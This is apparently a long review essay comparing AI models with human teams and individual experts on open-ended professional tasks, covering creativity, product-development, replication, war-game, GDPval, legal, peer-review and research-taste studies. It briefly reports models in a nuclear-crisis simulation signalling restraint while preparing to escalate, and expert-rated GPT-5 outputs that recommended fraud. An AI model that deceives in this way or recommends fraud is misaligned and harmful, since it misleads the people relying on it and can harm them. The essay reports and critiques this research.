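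Some failures would probably matter under almost any rules. In EnterpriseArena, Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books, so it based its plans on information about the company that it had not checked. A finance chief who did that would be dangerous in a real company too. Success is harder to interpret, since a strategy may win only because it suits the designer's assumptions.

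In Back Bay Battery, the new technology succeeds if the player funds the right improvements for long enough, so the game's design makes refusing to invest a mistake. In real industries, many promising technologies never find a market, and the same refusal could be wise. The students had an advantage because their course covered how new technologies disrupt established companies. A high score may partly measure whether a player accepts the theory behind the game.

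EnterpriseArena also simulates a milder kind of uncertainty than real managers face. It adds random variation to the company's results and uses set probabilities to determine whether each funding request succeeds. Real managers often don't know the probabilities, or even what could happen. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated randomness may not capture rare shocks or human irrationality. The Kickstarter tournament did involve an unknown future, but the task was only to predict which of two projects would raise more.

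Finally, each game limits what the player can do. Back Bay Battery accepts 14 numbers a year, and EnterpriseArena allows one action a month from a list of three. A real finance chief who is short of cash could renegotiate a contract, sell part of the loan book or call a lender who trusts them. Colleagues might know that a big customer is about to leave or that a rival is looking for a merger. The games exclude such options and information, which are among the main reasons companies give important decisions to teams.

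## Experiments in which teams do the work

Few experiments compare AI systems with people who talk to each other and hand in a joint answer. These experiments recruited students, product developers, academic researchers and national-security experts. The results range from a large AI lead to a large human lead, mostly because the tasks differed and because some researchers gave the AI systems much more freedom than others did.

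### Student teams with twelve minutes a problem

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the largest AI lead, in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. They recruited 462 people through university mailing lists and a participant pool at Cambridge Judge Business School. Just over half were students, 11% had full-time jobs, and the average age was 28. Each person received £15 for about an hour. They worked in 114 teams of three or six, and each team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one creative idea for each of three problems, out of six in the study. Some problems were serious, such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and two were fanciful, including a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

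The AI teams had three or six agents. Some teams used only GPT-4.1, some used only OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and others mixed o3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI teams followed various discussion rules and produced 4,541 ideas, compared with 341 from the human teams. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in the same plain style. Five trained judges, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated each one for novelty and usefulness. Hu and colleagues rescaled both ratings from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

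The AI teams averaged 0.297 for creativity and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI idea would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. Almost all of this lead came from novelty, where the AI teams averaged 0.532 and the human teams 0.309. For usefulness, the averages were 0.583 and 0.569. That difference was not statistically significant, and by the same calculation the AI idea would score higher only about 52% of the time.

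Professional judgement usually depends more on usefulness than on novelty. An advertising agency may want an original idea, but a frail patient deciding about surgery gains little from a recommendation just because it is unusual.

The AI teams' best ideas were also better. Their top 5% averaged 0.53 for creativity, a score that multiplies novelty by usefulness, against 0.37 for the human teams' top 5%. Hu and colleagues also report that AI teams took all 60 places in the six problems' top tens for creativity. That is only slightly more than the 56 or so expected if the two sides had been equally good, because AI teams supplied 93% of the ideas. Human teams took 12 of the 60 places in the top tens for novelty alone and 15 in those for usefulness alone, compared with about four expected from their share of the ideas. The human teams therefore did sometimes produce very novel or very useful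 ideas, but hardly ever ideas that were both.

The study provides little evidence about experts, because its participants had no case file to read and needed no specialist knowledge. A supply-chain manager might know that three competitors had tried an attractive idea and given it up, but judges reading a summary of about 100 words would have had trouble rewarding that knowledge.

The human teams may also have been weak even by student standards. Nobody worked alone, so the study can't show how much working in a group hurt performance, an effect called process loss that is common in brainstorming. The teams had only 12 minutes to both produce ideas and choose one. Teams of six scored no higher for creativity than teams of three (an average of 0.142 against 0.155, a difference that could easily be chance), although their ideas were somewhat more useful (0.600 against 0.553).

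Single models beat the human teams too. GPT-4.1 working alone scored 0.253, and o3 scored 0.289 or 0.306 depending on how much reasoning it did. The best team setup for each model scored 0.298 to 0.345. A single agent therefore achieved between 69% and 80% of the AI teams' lead over the human teams. The true share may be higher, since Hu and colleagues identified each model's best setup after seeing the scores.

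### AI teams against their own best member

Discussion helped GPT-4.1 agents more under some rules than others. When the agents listed ideas without discussing them and submitted the one they rated highest, they scored 0.212, worse than a single agent. Discussion without rules added only about 0.013. The most successful rule raised the score to 0.308. At each turn, one agent proposed a new idea, all the agents rated it alongside the current idea and some recent ones, and the highest-rated idea went forward. For o3 at high reasoning effort, the rules made little difference, and scores stayed between 0.322 and 0.345. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already do something like this deliberation internally.

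Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They put four different models in a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds and took a majority vote. The questions came from five tests with known answers, covering general knowledge, science, short factual questions, very hard academic problems and mathematics. According to the abstract and conclusion, the teams failed to match their expert member, with losses of up to 41.1%.

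That figure is easy to misread because the "expert" changes from question to question. The benchmark counts a question as correct if any of the four models got it right, which assumes that someone always knows which model to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests, the team scored 28.0% and this ideal selector 47.5%, a relative shortfall of (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5 = 41.1%. The same calculation gives 6.3% on the general-knowledge test. The teams did much better when compared with the single model that had the best overall score.

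| Test (100 questions each) | AI team | Best single model | Ideal choice of model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

On four of the five tests, the team scored within two points of its best member, a gap too small to show which was better with only 100 questions. The team was clearly behind only in mathematics. The ideal selector's score also includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time.

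Three group exercises from psychology provide better evidence for the claim in the paper's title. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon, and NASA's ranking is the answer key. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the expert reasoning behind the key and told the others which agent had it. Even so, across the three exercises, the teams' errors were 59% to 82% larger than the informed agent's errors when it worked alone. Telling the team which agent was informed made little difference in two of the exercises.

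The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one discussion, the informed agent explained that a heating unit was not worth moving up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise. In two of the exercises, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage, since an agent told to push the worst possible ranking did little damage. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old, so newer models may defer more sensibly.

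The two studies are compatible because they compare AI teams with different opponents. For example, if people score 0.15, a single model 0.30 and a team of models 0.25, the AI team beats the people but falls short of its best member. One model alone also often beat the group in the debates that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran between small models.

Whether teamwork helps also depends on the task. A creative idea can improve when another agent adds to it, but a compromise between a right and a wrong answer is usually wrong. Open-ended judgement includes both kinds of work. Agents drafting a market-entry plan can usefully borrow from one another, but a tumour board that disagrees about whether to operate can't recommend a compromise between surgery and no surgery.

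AI groups don't always beat human ones at creative search either. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to find a hidden word and received a score for how close in meaning each guess was. They played in chains, where each player made ten guesses and the next saw only the best guess so far. The 503 human players came from the recruitment site Prolific. Chains of only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with an average best score of 65. Chains of people did better, and chains that mixed people with Gemini did best, averaging 88. Chains that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 averaged 73, so variety between models explains only part of the benefit of adding people.

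The AI-only chains got stuck on similar words. Only 37% of their guesses in a game were distinct, and in 99% of rounds they mainly searched near the hint, even when it was poor. People moved further away when the hint scored badly. The models were simply asked for a one-word guess, so an instruction to search more widely might have helped a lot. The players also never talked, so they worked as a relay rather than a team. Still, the results show that the AI lead in novelty depends on the setup. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, asked for ideas that were both new and useful, and most of their discussion rules pushed the agents to replace or revise their ideas.

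### Product developers at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports a mid-2024 experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who had worked there for an average of ten to twelve years. In a one-day online workshop, they developed solutions to real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. They received no prize money, but the best proposals would go to their unit's leaders.

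The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, because the company normally uses very small teams like this at the start of product development. Most partners didn't know each other, and they talked over video. Participants with the AI tool got an hour's training. Business and technology experts rated the quality of each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. Each solution got more than three ratings on average.

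| Who did the work | Solutions | Quality gain over one person alone (standard deviations) | Share in the top tenth | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 412 words |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 925 words |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and possibly better. On average, individuals with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than pairs without it. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% interval from 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher, so a large advantage for the pairs is unlikely.

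Having a partner helped much less among people who rarely developed products. In this group, pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals without AI, while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher. Where product development was part of at least one partner's core job, pairs without AI gained 0.31 and individuals with AI gained 0.43. The AI tool therefore seems to have replaced some of what an experienced colleague provides.

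The results for the top tenth of solutions are less certain than the paper's discussion suggests. Its claim that pairs with AI were about three times as likely to produce a top solution compares them with individuals without AI. Pairs with AI placed 15.0% of their solutions in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% for pairs without AI (about 19 solutions to 11, p = 0.19). Their lead over individuals with AI was clearer (p = 0.061). A human partner plausibly still helps to produce exceptional work, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

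It also doesn't compare an AI system with a team, because no solution came from the AI tool alone. Some solutions must have been almost entirely the tool's work, since a substantial share of participants kept more than 75% of its sentences in what they submitted, but other participants kept none. Without an AI-only arm, we can't tell whether the people who rewrote the tool's work improved it.

Length may also have influenced the ratings, because solutions written with AI were more than twice as long. Against this, the paper reports that raters did not prefer longer solutions among those written without AI, and that people with AI already had better ideas in the first stage, before they developed one in detail. The second finding is stronger evidence, because the first leaves open whether raters liked the fluent detail that a language model adds. As in the student experiment, solutions made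 with AI were rated as more novel but not significantly different in feasibility. Raters also considered the AI solutions more promising for the business.

After listing five ideas, everyone chose one to develop, and this middle stage was the closest to professional judgement. Pairs without AI chose their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. People with AI still developed better ideas, because all five on their lists tended to be better.

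The paper suggests that the tool's agreeable feedback may have made people less critical, or that they understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them alone. It also notes that participants may not have used AI for the choice at all, so the result doesn't show that a model chooses badly. The result suggests that a colleague's disagreement is useful when a team has to reject four of its own ideas.

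The pairs were more like a quickly assembled project team than a department whose members have worked together for years. An earlier laboratory experiment, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), put 435 professionals and students in 122 teams of three to five. Teams had no AI, one shared ChatGPT or one for each member. Its conclusion is the one stated in its title. Like the Procter & Gamble study, it tested people using GPT-4, not the model on its own.

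### Researchers checking published studies

Human teams did best in an experiment with a longer and more technical task. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, asked 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to check published social-science papers. The organisers ran seven events between February and November 2024 and randomly formed 103 teams, usually of three people who used the same statistical software. Each team had seven hours with a paper, its data and its code. The reward was co-authorship of the resulting article, however well the team did.

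The teams had three tasks. The first was to reproduce selected results by running the original code on the original data. The second was to find errors in the code or data, which counted as major if they could affect the paper's claims. The third was to propose up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under a different reasonable choice of method. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the paper's method was sound.

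The organisers randomly assigned each team one of three sets of rules. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT (GPT-4 or GPT-4o) freely. AI-led teams could not read the paper or look at the data and code, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| Result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
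| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Reproducing a result has a right answer, and the organisers had already done it with small fixes such as changing file paths. The other two tasks need more judgement, because nobody tells the team how many errors there are or which checks are worth running. AI-led teams did worse on both. They didn't report significantly more false errors than the other teams, so their main problem was missing real ones.

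Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams (p = 0.006), even though the assisted teams could have ignored ChatGPT. Relying on it may have led people to read the code less closely, but two details make that explanation uncertain. Human-only teams that used the statistical program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups, so the advantage may depend on the software or on which papers those teams received. Also, AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, although the differences among these teams were not statistically significant.

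The AI-led figure needs even more careful interpretation, because each of those teams was three people acting as go-betweens for ChatGPT. They had to try its own Python environment first, although the original analyses used Stata or R. When that failed, they could run ChatGPT's code on their own computers. In later focus groups, participants described hallucinations, material that no longer fitted in the model's working memory, and long rounds of debugging. Brodeur and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound on what an autonomous system could do.

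The result also dates from 2024. Current agents can open a folder of files, run code in any language it contains, read the error message and try again without human help. This removes several of the obstacles that the AI-led teams faced, so 37% is not a sensible estimate for such an agent. The figure was imprecise even in 2024, because it came from only 35 teams and had a 95% interval from about 23% to 54%.

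The human-only results are less outdated because they don't depend on a model. They may understate what teams can do, since the reward didn't depend on performance and teams could leave early. Even so, three researchers finding 1.7 major errors in up to seven hours is a useful baseline for a current agent working on the same papers, as long as it can't look up the errors that have since been published. Cost is another reason to run that comparison. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study for reproductions at ten leading economics journals, so an agent slightly worse than a team could still be worth using as a first check.

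### National-security experts in a crisis game

In war games, expert teams make decisions that have no known correct answer. The best direct comparison with language models is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), for which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research and put them in 48 teams. Each team played the advisers to an American president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia boats had come close to an American aircraft-carrier group. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

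The game had two moves. In the first, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It had misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members, and the team had to plan what to do next. Across both moves, there were 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to military strikes.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately from the human players. In each game, one model read the briefing and the backgrounds of six imaginary players, wrote their discussion and then stated the team's choices. This is quite different from the AI teams in the other experiments, because a single model wrote every player's lines. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 such games for each setup and compared how often people and models chose each action.

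GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant. This is a loose standard with only 48 human teams. For an action that half of the teams choose, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points would count as a match.

Some of the differences could matter in a real crisis. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

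The simulated discussions were also poor. Lamparth and colleagues write that they maintained "a farcical harmony", with little real interaction between players. Making every player a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath produced no significant difference in the choices, whereas a real team's decision depends partly on who its members are.

These results do not show which side gave better advice, because the designers built the game to have no best action and could measure only how similar the choices were. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, made the choices most similar to the experts', which is a good reason not to treat similarity as quality. A large difference would not prove that a model was worse either, since experts can share a mistaken view of how China would respond.

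The models are also very old, and newer ones may behave differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises over 21 games and more than 300 turns. Each side chose its action without seeing the other's, and could signal restraint while preparing to escalate. But the models played only against each other or copies of themselves, so these games can't show how their decisions compare with an expert team's.

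## Blind comparisons of finished professional work

Most researchers who test AI systems on professional tasks run blind comparisons of finished documents, because watching teams at work is expensive. The human document is almost always the work of one professional, so these studies can't show how an AI system would do against a panel or a working team.

### Work samples from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval covers the widest range of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector they chose the five or so occupations with the highest total pay, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations include editors, estate agents and social workers.

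Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. At least three reviewers checked each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. Experts graded the models on a subset of 220, five per occupation. A typical task in the subset takes a professional about seven hours.

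The graders were other experts from the same occupation. They took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, compared with about two minutes per comparison in the study of clinical AI tools. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The human side probably had an advantage, because the person who supplied the human answer had also set the task and knew what the request meant. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals or their supervisors would commonly review such work. A firm's normal product is often one person's draft with a colleague's corrections, which may be better than the draft alone.

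In 2025 the human work usually won. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and GPT-5 had 39.0%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The margin of error on that figure is about two percentage points if all 1,980 comparisons are independent, and about seven if the nine comparisons on each task provide no more information than one. OpenAI's headline measure counts ties as wins for the model, so a score of 50% is slightly below parity. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model at 50% would win 40% and lose 50%.

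Presentation explains part of these scores. Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1's win rate was 48% on slides and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. Format may not be the only cause of these gaps, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. But Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with instructions mostly about checking its formatting. Much professional advice is plain text, so the overall win rates of 2025 probably made the models' judgement look better than it was.

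A win rate also counts all losses equally, though an employer might care more about the few catastrophic ones than about all the others. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common rating was acceptable but worse than the human's, and in 23% of ratings the expert thought GPT-5 should have won. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers failures such as wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, catastrophic failures made up a little under 2% of all its work.

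Scores have since risen a great deal. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals' work, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1%, so even if half of all its comparisons were ties, it would have won more than twice as often as it lost.

The announcement doesn't say whether experts or an AI judge did the grading. GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time in 2025. At that rate, a system whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons, so a score of 84.9% probably includes a fair number of ties or comes from graders who agree more often. These appear to be the latest scores against professionals. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.6 in July did not include one, and neither did its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article on that model's test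 results (October 2026).

GDPval leaves out some of the work that companies rely on teams to do, including tasks that depend on talking to other people or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its requests also contain everything the worker needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. The 2025 models' win rates were also highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

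### Why rankings of models don't measure them against experts

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a related test, GDPval-AA, that compares models only with each other. It reports Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists ratings of 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 962 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the standard Elo formula, the 266-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 means Fable 5 should win 82% of their comparisons. Such predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. The ratings therefore can't show how the models compare with professionals unless some of the ranked work comes from professionals.

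Connecting the two scales through models that have scores on both is risky, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. GPT-5.5's odds of winning or tying against professionals were 5.6 to 1, and Gemini's were 2.1 to 1. If a single scale covered both tests, these odds would imply that GPT-5.5 beats Gemini in about 73% of direct comparisons, but its 531-point lead on GDPval-AA implies 96%. Ties, noisier human graders and differences between the two tests could all contribute to the mismatch. A large gain on GDPval-AA may therefore mean only a small gain against professionals. For example, a model could climb the ranking by producing neater slides while professionals continued to win by noticing a missing contract clause.

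### Law professors choosing between answers

Good legal answers can reach opposite conclusions, so law is closer to open-ended judgement than many of GDPval's tasks are. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools, who all taught from the same casebook. The professors supplied questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. These covered what a case or rule says, how the law applies to new facts, and whether a rule is good policy.

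Each professor wrote short answers to some of the questions. So did two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the casebook. The systems got a target length based on professors' example answers. The professors then made 2,918 choices between pairs of unlabelled answers, each time picking the one they would rather give a student. They could not call a tie.

The 16 evaluators preferred Gemini's answer to a colleague's 75.9% of the time and NotebookLM's 74.8% of the time. Each evaluator chose the AI answers at least 56% of the time. They preferred Gemini's answers nearly as often on hypothetical cases (74.2%) as on questions about recalling cases and statutes (77.2%), so its lead didn't come mainly from questions with a right answer.

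Individual professors' win rates against the two systems ranged from 3% to 51%, and a statistical ranking based on all the comparisons placed the best professor between Gemini and NotebookLM. A team that deferred to its best member might therefore have matched the systems, but it would have had to know in advance who that was. The top score among the 16 professors was also probably due in part to luck.

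Professors could also flag an answer as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues'. One professor's answers were flagged 39.8% of the time, but excluding that professor would lower the human average only to about 10%. The lowest rate for any professor was 1.0%, below either system's. For a law school choosing who should answer students' questions, the flag rate may matter more than the win rate.

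Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard because they agreed with each other more often than the win rates alone would produce, but that is a low bar. Two professors who each picked Gemini 74% of the time at random would agree on 62% of pairs. The professors agreed only slightly more often on hypothetical cases, about 65% of the time. They agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, which is much better evidence of a common standard, even though policy questions have the least settled answers.

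Longer answers won more often. Salinas and colleagues tried to predict the professors' choices from length and six features of the writing, such as how easy it was to read and how often it cited legal authority. The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, so their content probably helped too, although the features leave out much of what makes up style.

The professors probably took the exercise seriously, since they apparently co-authored the paper. But they were writing quick explanations for students, whereas a lawyer who advises a client to settle has to find out what happened, guess what the other side will accept and judge how much risk the client can bear.

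The two AI systems date from 2025. To test newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge, after checking that it matched the majority of professors about as well as the professor who agreed with them most. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first among 11 systems, and all 11 beat the professors on average. The order of the systems is less certain than their lead over the professors. Newer systems didn't always rank higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

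### Reviews of academic papers

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with the strongest human reviews they could find. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review drafts before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

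The experiment covered 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews. Ten papers had two reviewers and the rest had one, so the AI was again compared with individual reviewers, not teams. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For one, it had only the anonymised paper and the guidelines the human reviewers had followed. For the other, it had instructions written for an AI system and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

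The AI judge was GPT-5.5, made by a rival company. Before comparing any reviews, it listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that neither review could influence the list. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which review was which. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred the AI reviews, and King and Worthington report that the AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion.

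The editors' verdict matters because an AI judge may simply favour AI prose. King and Worthington looked for that bias by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and invented no sources. A model might also have information about what happened to an older paper after submission, including later published criticisms, so they tested for that too.

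The result applies to the kind of review rapidPeer asks for, which gives comprehensive, constructive comments and does not concentrate on whether a paper is good enough for a journal. An AI system can comment on every section without getting tired. A journal editor also needs to know whether one of 15 problems is serious enough to reject the paper. The experiment did not test publication decisions or whether the authors' revisions improved their papers.

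King and Worthington describe two other studies from 2026, with mixed results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written each review. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, since a review that makes fewer points can still be rated higher for quality, and the studies involved different models, fields and reviewers.

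The makers of CMU Paper Reviewer, an AI reviewing tool, set a tougher standard by comparing AI with the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 matched or beat that reviewer on 48.6% of papers. If a paper has three human reviewers, an equally good fourth would come first only a quarter of the time, so GPT-5.2 was probably better than a typical reviewer and close to the best of a small group. But an editor reads all the reports, and three reviewers who notice different problems can be more useful together than the best of them alone. An editor can also add an AI review to the human ones, as the AAAI-26 conference did.

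### Who picks better research questions?

A request, a student's question or a submitted paper gives an AI system its task. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth their time, and models have done less well at that.

For their SnyderBench test, described in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, working from summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, who had supervised Hall's doctorate. Doctoral students and AI judges then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach us more about something important.

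GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest simple comparisons, such as between states with and without a policy, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Almost all of the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder on design. They look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. But most of them still choose questions that the graders consider less valuable than Snyder's.

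The choice of opponent may account for some of this split. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since, so his designs should be easier to beat than those of a leading researcher today. But his questions should be unusually hard to beat, because Hall and Myers used heavily cited papers from a long career, while the models had no comparable chance to discard their weaker ideas.

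The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful concept, or whether people value a question partly because a human asked it. But there could still be a real difference in quality despite low agreement. If every grader prefers Snyder's questions 60% of the time, with the exceptions falling at random, two graders will agree on only 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

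*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good research proposal in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to find attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

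The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. A pair qualified if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference served as the correct answer. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person matched it 77% of the time. Models matched it about 41% to 60% of the time, and Fable 5 matched it most often.

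With so few pairs, Fable 5's 60% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points, which makes it barely distinguishable from guessing. Allowing for mistakes in the answer key would raise its accuracy only to about 64%. Every other model Baig and colleagues tested, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range expected from guessing.

Baig and colleagues identify two reasons for the poor scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. This bias makes a model poorly suited to recognising when the question itself was not worth much. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

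The human judgements were not very reliable either. Researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%, and with about 70 comparisons at each stage, that rise could be chance. The 77% therefore describes a small set of cases in which somebody felt sure. Researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion.

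### When someone else has set the target

AI systems do much better at research when they have a fixed problem and can measure their progress. For example, if an agent has to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and has a good test for sycophancy, it can try many methods and keep whichever scores best. It doesn't need to know in advance which idea is promising.

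Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, limited that advantage by restricting the number of experiments each side could run. They set eight machine-learning problems, in areas such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. The researcher, either a human or a model, proposed an experiment, and the same AI coder ran it and reported the result in both cases. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on one high-end chip or five days had passed.

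The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, without AI help in planning experiments or interpreting results, and only the best attempt counted. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that where the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model needed about 17. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

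This comes closer to beating a group than most of these comparisons do, because the human score on each problem was the best of about three people's, chosen after the fact. The experts still worked alone, so they couldn't combine ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to be easy to score and to give quick feedback. Their definition of research taste includes choosing the problem, but they tested only what comes after that choice.

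### Is choosing the problem really the weak point?

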